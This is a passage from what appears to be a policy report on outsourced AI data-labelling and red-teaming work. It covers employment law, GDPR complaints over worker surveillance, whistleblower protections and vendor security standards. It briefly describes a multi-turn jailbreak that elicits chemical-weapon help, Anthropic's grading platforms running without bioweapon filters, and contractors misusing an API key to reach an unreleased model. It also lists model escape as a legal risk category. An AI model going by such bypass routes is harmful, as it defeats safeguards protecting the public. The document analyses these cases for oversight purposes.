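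The union wants Alphabet held jointly responsible for the raters. Google told Wired that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their employment and working conditions. Google influenced the work, for example by telling raters not to skip specialised prompts. But GlobalLogic passed on that instruction, so it may count as indirect control, which is not enough under the board's rule. The raters would have a better case if they could show that Google's managers had set their hours or chosen who would lose their jobs.

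The board did once find Google to be a joint employer of about 40 people in Texas who worked on YouTube Music for the vendor Cognizant. The workers voted unanimously to unionise in 2023, Google refused to bargain, and in January 2024 the board ruled that the refusal was illegal. Google's contract with Cognizant then ended. A federal appeals court set the ruling aside a year later because without a contract there was nothing left to bargain over. A lab that ends a vendor's contract for ordinary business reasons can therefore end the dispute over whether it was an employer.

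### Kenya's rulings on Meta

Kenyan judges have gone further than American ones toward treating the client company as the employer. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Sama and Meta in 2022 over working conditions and alleged union-busting. More than 180 other moderators brought a second case in 2023, after Sama stopped moderating for Meta and took steps to lay them off. Meta objected that it was a foreign company and did not employ the moderators.

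In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya of Kenya's employment court found in an interim ruling that Meta was the moderators' primary employer and Sama its agent. He reasoned that Meta provided the work and the digital workspace. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to proceed against Meta. Neither decision established that Meta had mistreated anyone or owed them money.

Ongaya's reasoning could affect other labs. If owning the digital workspace helps make a company the employer, a lab that protects its files by having vendors' staff work inside the lab's own system takes on more legal risk in Kenya than one that sends the files out. Mercor says many of its customers have the work done inside their own systems.

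In response to the rulings, Kenya's Senate majority leader, Aaron Cheruiyot, sponsored a bill in late 2024 to make the outsourcing company, not its client, liable for such claims. Supporters of the bill feared that foreign clients would otherwise take their business elsewhere. Meta's departure and Sama's liquidation suggest that fear has some basis, but workers would lose out if a bankrupt vendor were the only company they could sue.

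### Europe's presumption of employment

The European Union's Platform Work Directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to bring their laws into line with it. It covers companies that organise paid work through a website or app and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It applies to online work as well as driving and delivery, and the company can be based anywhere if the work is done in the EU. The directive would probably cover both Outlier and Mercor.

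If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a worker, national law must presume that she is its employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Each member state still defines control itself, with guidance from the EU's Court of Justice. The full-time freelancer would have a strong case in most countries, but she would have to show some facts before the presumption applied, whereas California's test presumes employment from the start.

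The directive also stops platforms from avoiding these duties by adding a subcontractor. People hired through an intermediary must have the same level of protection as those who contract with the platform directly, and states can make the companies jointly liable where appropriate. This would help someone hired by a local agency to work on Outlier. It does much less to reach OpenAI or Google, because the rules cover intermediaries between the platform and the worker, and the lab is the platform's customer. That limit would not apply to a lab that ran such a platform itself.

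Several countries had their own presumptions of employment before the deadline. Spain's 2021 law covers only delivery riders, so it does not help labellers. Belgium and Portugal introduced broader rules in 2023, and Croatia followed in 2024. In Portugal, the signs of employment include supervising work in real time or checking its quality electronically, so quality checks that would be neutral under the American rule can count against a platform there. These older laws may not include everything the directive requires.

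A worker in a country that missed the deadline cannot simply enforce the directive against a private company. The country's courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the European Commission can take the government to court.

### The complaints about Outlier

On 27 October 2026 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, each on behalf of an Outlier worker. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two went to Austria's data-protection authority and one each to those of France, Italy and the Netherlands. Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so no single lead regulator handles the cases, and the authorities could reach different conclusions.

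The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers monitor people while they work and that the site records keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Workers must also give identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company, and the complaints describe these checks as invasive and repeated without explanation. The complaints also allege that Scale never answered workers who asked for their own data.

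Scale told The Register that the claims were unfounded and inaccurate, and that Outlier discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

Consent may be a weak defence, because under the GDPR people must be free to refuse. European regulators doubt that employees usually are, because they depend on the employer. Outlier's workers are nominally self-employed, but noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) argues that they have to accept biometric checks to earn money. Scale could instead argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing fraud. That could justify some activity logging, but not facial biometrics, which need a narrower legal ground.

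### What monitoring does for security

The security case is strongest for identity checks, because comparing the user's face with the one on file is a direct way to find rented accounts. The Platform Work Directive bans platforms from identifying a worker by searching a database of many people's biometric data, but allows them to check that she is who she says she is, if the check complies with the GDPR.

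Repeating the check, however, locks out more honest workers. Suppose 200 of a platform's 10,000 accounts are rented, and a face check catches 95% of impostors but wrongly rejects 1% of honest users. One round catches 190 impostors and locks out 98 honest workers. With monthly checks and independent errors, about 11% of honest workers would be locked out at least once a year. Real errors probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those with poor cameras, which is worse for them. A platform could check more often on sensitive projects than on ordinary ones, and have a person review each rejection quickly. The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account.

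Keystroke records are more limited. They can show that an answer was pasted in all at once, but a worker can avoid this by retyping a chatbot's text. They also can't stop someone from photographing a screen. A vendor could protect files better by keeping them in a remote workspace that blocks downloads and logs who opens each file. This still involves monitoring, but more of the confidential material than of the worker.

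Monitoring also creates new data that can be stolen. A replay of a work session may contain the task itself, so a vendor that stores replays could be keeping a second copy of the lab's instructions. Identity checks also give the vendor copies of passports and face videos, the kind of files that Lapsus$ claims to have taken from Mercor.

Advertising trackers have no comparable security benefit. "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" asked Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, in a statement that Rijo quotes. Labs have reason to ask this too, because if the allegation is right, a Facebook tracker on Outlier's pages could give Meta information about the data Scale's other customers are buying, which is what Google feared when Meta bought its stake in Scale.

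## Can an outsourced worker report danger safely?

A worker's legal status also affects how well she is protected if she reports a danger. Most American whistleblower laws, which forbid punishing people for reporting wrongdoing or danger, protect only employees, and usually only against their own employer. An outsourced worker who finds a dangerous flaw in a model works for a different company from the one that can fix it.

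### What followed the Appen letter

Ed Stackhouse rated answers from Google's chatbot Bard for the vendor Appen. In May 2023 he wrote to members of Congress that the speed at which raters had to work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. Bloomberg later reported that raters had as little as three minutes for some answers. About two weeks after the letter, Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five other raters, according to the Washington Post. Appen blamed business conditions. The Alphabet Workers Union complained to the National Labor Relations Board, and later announced that Appen had offered to rehire all six with back pay.

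Labour law probably helped the raters more than whistleblower law did. They were Appen's employees and had campaigned together for better conditions, and federal law forbids employers from punishing employees for that. It does not cover freelancers, and it probably would not help an employee who acted alone and warned about a model without mentioning working conditions.

In January 2024 Google gave notice that it would end its contract with Appen. The contract had brought in $82.8 million the year before, about 30% of Appen's revenue. No public evidence connects that decision with the letter. But if a lab did end a contract because of a warning, the vendor's workers would find that very hard to prove.

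### Four people who find the same flaw

Suppose a lab is two weeks from releasing a model. Four people in California each discover that the model will give expert help with a chemical weapon if the user spreads the request over several conversations. They are a safety researcher employed by the lab, a red-teamer employed by a vendor, a freelancer on a vendor's platform, and a tester at an outside evaluator. Each tells a manager, who says the release will go ahead.

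If the researcher takes her concern further, the lab can dismiss her or, as OpenAI did with Kokotajlo, threaten her equity. The vendor can dismiss the red-teamer, and the lab can remove her without dealing with her directly, by asking the vendor to move her or by ending the project. The lab may not have to ask, because a vendor that earns half its profit from one client has its own reasons to silence an employee who embarrasses that client.

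The platform can close the freelancer's account or stop offering her tasks. Platforms often have no work for weeks at a time, so she may never find out whether she was punished. The tester's employer will probably support him, because finding flaws is its business. But the lab can refuse the evaluator access to its next model, or sue over a confidentiality agreement.

### What California protects

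California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, forbids employers to punish employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. They can report to a government agency or to someone with authority over them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not protect contractors, or employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

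A California appeals court held in 2013 that section 1102.5 also covers reports about other people's violations, so the vendor's red-teamer could report the lab. But SB 53 does not stop a lab from releasing a dangerous model, so the flaw she found is not itself a violation. The law does require a large developer to comply with its published safety framework. She would have a good claim to protection if the lab had promised in its framework not to release a model with this weakness, but she would first have to know which lab she was working for and read the framework.

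SB 53 goes further for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public even if the lab has broken no law. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

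- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The lab's researcher qualifies, because the flaw involves a chemical weapon that could kill more than 50 people. She might not qualify if she had instead found that the model encouraged suicidal users to harm themselves. Even 200 resulting deaths in a year would be separate incidents, and none would fit the list. LawAI also notes that SB 53 leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs a model to commit, however large.

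SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger, according to the legislative summary in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The San Francisco Public Press understood the law to protect most reports only after someone has been hurt, but that seems mistaken. Most of the law's "critical safety incidents" do involve actual harm, but for whistleblowers that list mainly defines which employees are covered.

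The fine for retaliation is small. LawAI explains that retaliation falls under the Labor Code's maximum of $10,000 per violation. A company at SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in under 11 minutes. By comparison, the state can seek up to $1 million when a large developer breaks the law's disclosure rules. The employee's lawsuit is a bigger threat to the lab. Once she shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the lab has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. She can also ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues. But Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, observes that SB 53 does not specify back pay or damages and allows agreements that send disputes to private arbitration.

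### How SB 53 lost its contractors

Early drafts of SB 53 allowed any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer to qualify for protection. SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have done the same for almost anyone who worked on AI development. The San Francisco Public Press compared versions of SB 53 and found that the narrower definition appeared between 2 and 5 September 2025.

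The Assembly committee's analysis, prepared for a hearing on 11 September, lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Ganz and Koch add in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that legislators also cut protection for outside evaluators at the last minute.

The record shows that industry objected to the early protections, but not who asked for the change. Gandhi of Encode AI said that AI companies had pressed the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, about bad publicity and the loss of proprietary information. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details. The Senate Rules Committee released opponents' letters objecting to the protections, but disclosed no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

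Gandhi's concern about trade secrets is weak here because SB 53 protects only reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It also exempts reports to the attorney general from public-records requests and requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets before sharing those reports.

Congress also accepted part of this risk in 2016 when it passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The Act gives people immunity from trade-secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. This immunity covers the freelancer too, but it does not protect her from losing work, and it does not apply to reports of dangers that involve no suspected violation.

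Gandhi's other concern, misuse, is more serious for vendors than for most employers because vendors remove so many workers. Suppose a platform has 10,000 freelancers and removes 2% of them each month for poor work. If one in a hundred of those removed claimed that the platform was punishing them for a safety report, the platform would face 24 such disputes a year, and some of the claims would be false.

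Aviation, car and rail companies face this risk too. Federal law forbids a railway's contractors and subcontractors to punish an employee who reports a hazardous condition in good faith. Similar federal laws cover airlines' contractors and car parts suppliers. Under the aviation law, an employer wins if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action even without the report, and the Labor Department can order a person who complains in bad faith to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. A vendor that keeps dated records of a worker's poor performance should be able to defeat a false claim.

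These laws are a good precedent for the vendor's red-teamer but a weaker one for the freelancer, because they mostly protect contractors' employees rather than self-employed people. The San Francisco Public Press's comparison does not make that distinction.

### Could SB 53 cover some contractors anyway?

Some lawyers think the law may still cover a few outsourced workers. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a note for employers, suggests that developers make sure their service providers and contractors comply, because California defines employees broadly and can hold two companies liable as joint employers. Ganz and Koch also think a good lawyer could argue that the law covers certain contractors. LawAI thinks the case is strongest for those who work full-time for one company on long contracts.

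A court would probably give weight to the fact that legislators deliberately removed contractors. But that would not defeat the claim of a worker who is an employee under the state's employment test, because legislators did not remove employees whom a company has mislabelled as contractors.

The vendor's red-teamer has a harder case, because she would have to show that the lab was her joint employer and that she was responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. She might succeed if the lab's own staff directed her chemical weapons testing every day, but someone who grades a chatbot's tone would have little chance.

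### New York and the European Union

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects people who report a violation of the law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no threshold of 50 victims, and LawAI reads it as covering serious harm to even one person. Since 2022 it has also protected independent contractors who work for an employer's business and are not employers themselves. The RAISE Act, the AI safety law New York passed in 2025, leaves whistleblowers to rely on this existing protection.

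The freelancer would therefore be better off in New York than in California, but two conditions could limit her protection. She must make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, unless an exception applies, such as the one for imminent and serious danger. The danger must also come from an activity, policy or practice of "the employer". If that is the vendor, a report about the lab's decision to release a model may fall outside the law. She could argue that the lab is her employer too, or that the vendor's own work contributes to the danger. A freelancer hired directly by the lab would avoid this problem.

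The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 addresses outsourcing much more directly. It covers employees, self-employed people, and anyone who works under the supervision and direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. Its examples of retaliation include blacklisting and cancelling a contract for services. It also protects companies that the whistleblower works for, so a lab may not end a vendor's contract in retaliation for a report by one of the vendor's employees. If the lab ended the contract after such a report, it would have to prove that it had another reason.

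Since August 2026 the directive has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. It does not cover every danger, but the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a lab that knew its model could help with chemical weapons and did nothing might well be in breach. A worker needs only reasonable grounds to believe her information is true.

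Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so the details vary by country. It is unclear how much the directive would help a reviewer in Nairobi whose employer and client are both outside the EU.

### The bills in Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate with five co-sponsors in May 2025, would change more for AI workers than any other bill. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues credited the version proposed for the annual defence bill with extending protection to contractors, but the original text already included them.

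Besides violations of federal law, the bill covers reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. They argue that a worker would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to a token fix. This may overstate the burden, because the bill also protects a worker who reasonably but wrongly believed there was such a failure. Even so, an outsourced worker often cannot see how the lab responded, so she would have little basis for that belief.

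The bill defines the employer as whoever pays the worker, so a freelancer would gain protection against her platform. But the lab usually pays the vendor rather than her, so on a plain reading the bill would not stop the lab from having her removed.

The same definition limits whom she can tell. The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement and Congress, and to people at the worker's own employer who supervise her or can deal with the problem. If the vendor's red-teamer emailed the lab's safety team, the people best able to fix the flaw, the bill probably would not protect her.

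Gitau and colleagues find the same gap for evaluators, some of whom work with labs unpaid. They propose covering anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They also want the ban on retaliation to apply to any company that can influence a person's work through a contract.

They cite *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that a law protecting whistleblowers at public companies also covers employees of those companies' private contractors. The workers in that case were suing their own employers, private firms that managed mutual funds. The ruling therefore supports protecting a vendor's red-teamer from retaliation by the vendor, but it offers less support for the proposal when the lab retaliates.

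A worker who won under the bill would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes reasonable legal fees. The sums would be small for a freelancer. If she earned $350 a week, roughly the average at Mercor, and lost ten weeks' work, double back pay would be $7,000. Few lawyers would take such a case if they had to be paid from that sum, so the provision on legal fees matters. Reinstatement would be of little use if the project had ended, as Katya's first one did after two days. The bill would let a worker take her case to a federal court if the Labor Department had not decided it within 180 days, even if her contract required arbitration.

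None of this is law yet. The Senate bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Representative Jay Obernolte's companion bill went to the House Committee on Education and Workforce, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Both bills will expire unless they pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The proposal has another chance of passing as part of the defence bill. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' versions in mid-October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, the House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. The full Senate would have to approve Grassley and Coons's amendment, which would then have to survive negotiations with the House. The Great American AI Act, a much wider bipartisan proposal with its own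 whistleblower protections, was still a draft in August. Sayidali and colleagues welcomed its protections only "to an extent".

### The bill for government contractors

A separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026), is much closer to becoming law. It would protect federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients, their employees, and people who provide personal services to the federal government. Its title could mislead AI workers, because the bill does not cover contractors of private companies in general.

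The Senate passed its version on 21 May, as the floor record on congress.wiki (2026) shows. The House passed its own unanimously on 20 July, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026). Unlike the Senate version, the House version left out contractors who work for intelligence agencies, according to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*.

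On 30 November the House took up the Senate's bill. The schedule in Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026) listed it "as amended". Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that the bill won a voice vote, but the member in charge then objected that too few members were present. The House postponed the question.

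Some AI workers may still benefit, because labs and vendors also sell to the government. Existing law protects employees of federal contractors who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and the House text keeps that protection without requiring the danger to involve the government's contract. The lab's safety researcher might therefore already have federal protection if her employer has a federal contract. This depends partly on the type of agreement. OpenAI's $200 million award from the Defense Department in 2025 was an "other transaction agreement", which is legally different from an ordinary procurement contract.

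The freelancer is unlikely to qualify, because writing rubrics for a commercial chatbot does not make her a federal subcontractor, even though the lab also has a military customer.

### What the law offers each of the four

The table shows whom each law would protect if the person worked in that place, and against whom.

| | Who could punish them, and how | California | New York | European Union | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed |
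|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's safety researcher | Lab: dismissal, loss of equity | Violations of the law, and dangers above SB 53's thresholds | Violations and substantial dangers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Violations, and dangers the lab has not properly addressed |
| Vendor's red-teamer | Vendor: dismissal. Lab: removal from the project, or ending the vendor's contract | Violations only, against the vendor | Probably only dangers or violations in the vendor's own practices | Same breaches, against the vendor and the lab | Same reports as the researcher, but only against the vendor |
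| Freelancer on a platform | Platform: closing her account or withholding tasks. Lab: ending the project | Nothing, unless she is legally an employee | Same as the vendor's red-teamer | Same as the vendor's red-teamer | Same reports, but only against the platform |
| Evaluator's tester | Evaluator: dismissal. Lab: refusing access, or suing | Violations only, against the evaluator | Probably only dangers or violations in the evaluator's own practices | Same breaches, against the evaluator and the lab | Same reports, but only against the evaluator |

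The rules differ most in how they treat the client, the AI lab. Only the EU's directive clearly forbids a lab from punishing a vendor or evaluator because one of its workers reported something. An American law that protected contractors too would still allow this kind of punishment unless it also restricted what the lab could do.

### Confidentiality agreements and unnamed clients

California limits what a confidentiality agreement can forbid employees to report, but those limits don't cover freelancers. Section 1102.5 bars employers from using a rule or policy to stop employees from reporting violations to the government, and SB 53 bars developers from using a contract to stop covered employees from making protected reports. Ganz and Koch warn that confidentiality agreements can stop evaluators from going to a regulator, even when the danger is extreme.

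A court might refuse to enforce an agreement against a worker who had warned the authorities about a chemical weapon. But the worker would have to risk a lawsuit to find out, and many people would obey the agreement without asking a lawyer. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, argues that restrictive agreements have discouraged workers from contacting the government.

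Grassley's bill would prevent a contract from waiving a worker's rights. Gitau and colleagues think this protection comes too late, because it helps a worker only after she has spoken up and suffered for it. They propose copying a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that bans companies from impeding reports. Labs could do something similar now by requiring every vendor's agreement to state that workers may report dangers to named authorities. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already encourages such a notice, because a company that leaves it out of a contract with an employee or contractor loses the right to some damages.

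When the client is kept secret, the freelancer may also know a project only by its code name, so she cannot look up the lab's safety framework or tell the attorney general which company to contact. Nor can she tell whether the model is about to be released or is an old version that the lab deliberately made unsafe for an experiment. Her report may be a false alarm, which is a good reason to give her someone to ask. A lab that wanted to stay anonymous could have the vendor put a reference number on each project so that a regulator could identify the lab without telling the worker.

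### Hotlines, and whether vendors' staff may use them

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and tell its officers and directors about disclosures and its responses at least quarterly. LawAI thinks other employees can most likely use the channel to report violations. Vendors' staff and freelancers have no right to use it, though nothing in the law prevents a lab from letting them.

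The EU's directive has a similar gap. Companies with 50 or more workers must generally have an internal reporting channel for their own workers, but they can choose whether to open it to contractors and suppliers' staff. A worker who can't use the lab's channel can report directly to a public authority and still be protected. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the most powerful models, has its own channel for whistleblowers.

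A vendor's hotline may work well for a complaint about a supervisor, but it is a poor substitute for reporting a problem with the model directly to the lab. The vendor has to pass the report on, and it may not want to tell its largest customer that a release is unsafe. A lab could avoid this by printing its safety team's address in every set of project guidelines and requiring vendors not to punish anyone who uses it.

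California does let outsourced workers contact the state. Anyone with information about a possible violation can call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, and the attorney general must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. SB 53 also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. A flaw that has not yet hurt anyone would probably not count as a critical safety incident. The freelancer can still tell the state about it, but she has no protection against losing work for doing so.

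An outsourced worker may also doubt that anyone will act on her report. In a survey of employees at frontier labs by Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative, every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch think SB 53 could help by forcing the state to build expertise, and report that the attorney general's office has announced plans to hire an AI expert.

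Anonymous reporting works best on large projects. If 500 labellers see the same guidelines, a report about them could come from any of the 500. But if one of six red-teamers found the chemical-weapon flaw, the lab could search its records for the conversation and see whose account produced it. A regulator could protect her by reproducing the flaw and showing the lab those results instead of her conversation. If the model is unreleased, the regulator would first need the lab to give it access.

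## Do supply-chain security standards close the gaps?

A lab that wants a vendor to protect its files, or to let workers contact its safety team, has to put that in a contract. For the security terms, it can borrow from general standards for supply-chain risk management, the practice of finding and limiting the security risks that suppliers bring. On paper, these standards cover vendors and their workers quite well. Documents written for AI do this less well, mostly because they were meant to prevent the theft of model weights.

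### What the general standards require

The most detailed guidance comes from NIST, the US government's standards agency. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) recommends that a customer assess a supplier before signing a contract. The contract should list the security requirements, the evidence the customer will accept and how the customer will check it. While the contract runs, the customer should monitor the supplier, and the supplier should pass the requirements on to its subcontractors and agree to report security problems.

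The guidance covers any purchase that could put the customer's information at risk, so it includes labelling vendors even though they sell human judgment rather than software. Customers should also plan for changes in a supplier's ownership, such as Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI.

Boyens and colleagues recommend that customers extend their screening and insider-threat programmes to contractors' and subcontractors' staff with access to the customers' systems. They also say individual contractors should have to accept the rules of behaviour before getting access. Katya's background check and contract with Mercor roughly match this guidance, but a lab that followed it would also verify that Mercor had completed both.

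NIST's longer catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, contains a control on external personnel, reproduced in FedRAMP's *Personnel Security*. It requires the customer to set security requirements for a provider's staff and monitor compliance, and the provider to report when someone with login details leaves or changes jobs. NIST's explanation, reprinted by Open Security Architecture, lists "testing or assessment services" among these providers, so the control covers evaluators such as Irregular. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 SA-9*, a control on external services requires continuing checks that a provider meets the customer's security requirements. Another control requires the customer to review its suppliers at regular intervals.

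NIST leaves many details to the customer. Its control on external personnel lets the customer set the deadline for a provider to report a departure. A lab could choose one hour or 30 days and comply either way. If a vendor removes 200 freelancers a month, a 30-day deadline could leave about 200 former freelancers with working logins at any given time.

Federal agencies have to follow the catalogue, but a private company does so only by choice or because a contract demands it.

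The international equivalent is ISO/IEC 27036, a four-part series on security in supplier relationships. Its second part covers planning, choosing a supplier, agreeing terms, managing the work and ending the relationship. The last stage matters for vendors whose projects can stop after two days, because someone has to recover the lab's files and close the accounts. The series applies to any information the customer identifies as sensitive, which could include guidelines and test environments. In practice, companies usually seek certification under a related standard, ISO/IEC 27001, which covers a company's whole security programme and has only a few controls on suppliers.

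### What a SOC 2 report tells a lab

A vendor often sends customers a SOC 2 report to show that it is secure. An independent accountant writes the report under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor's managers describe the system they want examined, and the accountant judges whether the description is fair and the controls are suitable. A Type 1 report covers a single date, while for a Type 2 report the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year. Every report covers security, and the vendor can add confidentiality, privacy, availability or the integrity of its data processing.

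A SOC 2 report is an auditor's opinion about a system that the vendor has defined, not a certificate that the vendor is secure. The vendor may leave a subcontractor's controls out of the examination if the report discloses this, and freelancers' own laptops may also fall outside the system. The report may also list controls that the customer has to operate, such as telling the vendor to close an account. A lab that doesn't read the report may assume that the vendor is operating these controls when nobody is.

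Passing an audit does not rule out a serious breach through a supplier. In September 2013 the American retailer Target was certified under the payment card industry's security standard. About two months later, thieves used a refrigeration contractor's stolen login to get into Target's network and took some 40 million card numbers. One case cannot show that audits are useless, since nobody counts the break-ins they prevent. The British government reports that organisations with its basic Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer cyber-insurance claims, though some of that difference probably reflects the kind of company that applies for the scheme.

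### Standards written for AI

Many AI developers measure their security against five levels that Sella Nevo and colleagues proposed in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND. Each level is defined by the attacker it should withstand. Level 3 should stop attacks by criminal gangs and ordinary insiders that involve up to about ten skilled people and $1 million. Level 4 should stop the routine operations of the most capable states, which involve about 100 people and $10 million.

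RAND's levels cover only the model weights. Under them, vendors' workers matter only to the extent that they could help someone reach the weights. Most labellers could not, because they send a model questions through a web page. A lab could reach Level 4 and still leave its guidelines in documents that anyone with the link can open.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories must protect their models against unauthorised access as well as theft. They must approve each person who can reach an unreleased model's weights, including through an interface, and check the list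 of approved people at least every six months. They must also put sandboxes around models and look for signs of tampering in training data, so the chapter covers labelling vendors' work even where it does not cover the workers.

The chapter's rules on personnel are narrower. They require labs to run background checks on contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. This group probably excludes red-teamers who can only chat with an unreleased model and labellers who can read confidential guidelines.

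The chapter covers evaluators in more detail. They must have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols", but the chapter does not define "appropriate". The lab must give them enough time, and the chapter's example for most tests is 20 business days. Irregular, by contrast, typically has two or three days to deliver results. A lab also may not retaliate against independent evaluators for their testing or findings if the evaluators meet conditions such as protecting user data. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The chapter has no comparable rule to protect a vendor's labellers from losing a project.

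The labs' own frameworks also concentrate on weights. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect in July 2026 and uses RAND's Level 4 as a rough security benchmark for models that could help create new biological weapons or automate AI research. It mentions contractors only in its recommendations for models that can automate research, where Anthropic wants developers to stop employees and contractors from getting around internal rules on how they use models. That recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers do not. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses RAND's levels to set its protection against the theft of weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, includes supply-chain security among its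 controls but gives far less detail than NIST.

Protecting model weights first makes sense because someone who steals them can run the model indefinitely and strip out its safeguards, and the lab cannot take them back. But a person can also do harm by using a model that stays on the lab's computers.

### A gap in Anthropic's vendor platforms

Anthropic found such a weakness in the platforms where people grade Claude's answers. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two sets of protections introduced in May 2025. One protected the model weights. The other made it harder to use the models for catastrophic harm, and relied on automatic filters that block help with biological weapons.

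From that month until April 2026, those filters did not run on the grading platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's August risk report. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access without the filters and produced some 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic left vetting to its vendors, many of which could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kinds of attacker that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic thought that such an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of these vendors.

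Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clear misuse. This is fairly reassuring about the outcome, although it depends on one model's ability to recognise dangerous questions. It is much weaker evidence that vendor screening works, because there may have been no attackers among the applicants.

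NIST's guidance on screening contractors covers this weakness, but a standard for protecting weights would not have. Anthropic now acknowledges that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic found and published this gap itself. No other lab has published anything comparable, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was more careless than other labs or more open.

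The risk report may also help explain how outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model, and then used models outside their assigned work. They could reach Mythos Preview this way for about two weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April. The timing fits the case Bloomberg reported two weeks after Anthropic announced the model. But they may be separate incidents, because The Next Web does not connect them and Bloomberg's source described legitimate permission and a guessed address, not a stolen key.

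### Would the controls have stopped the incidents?

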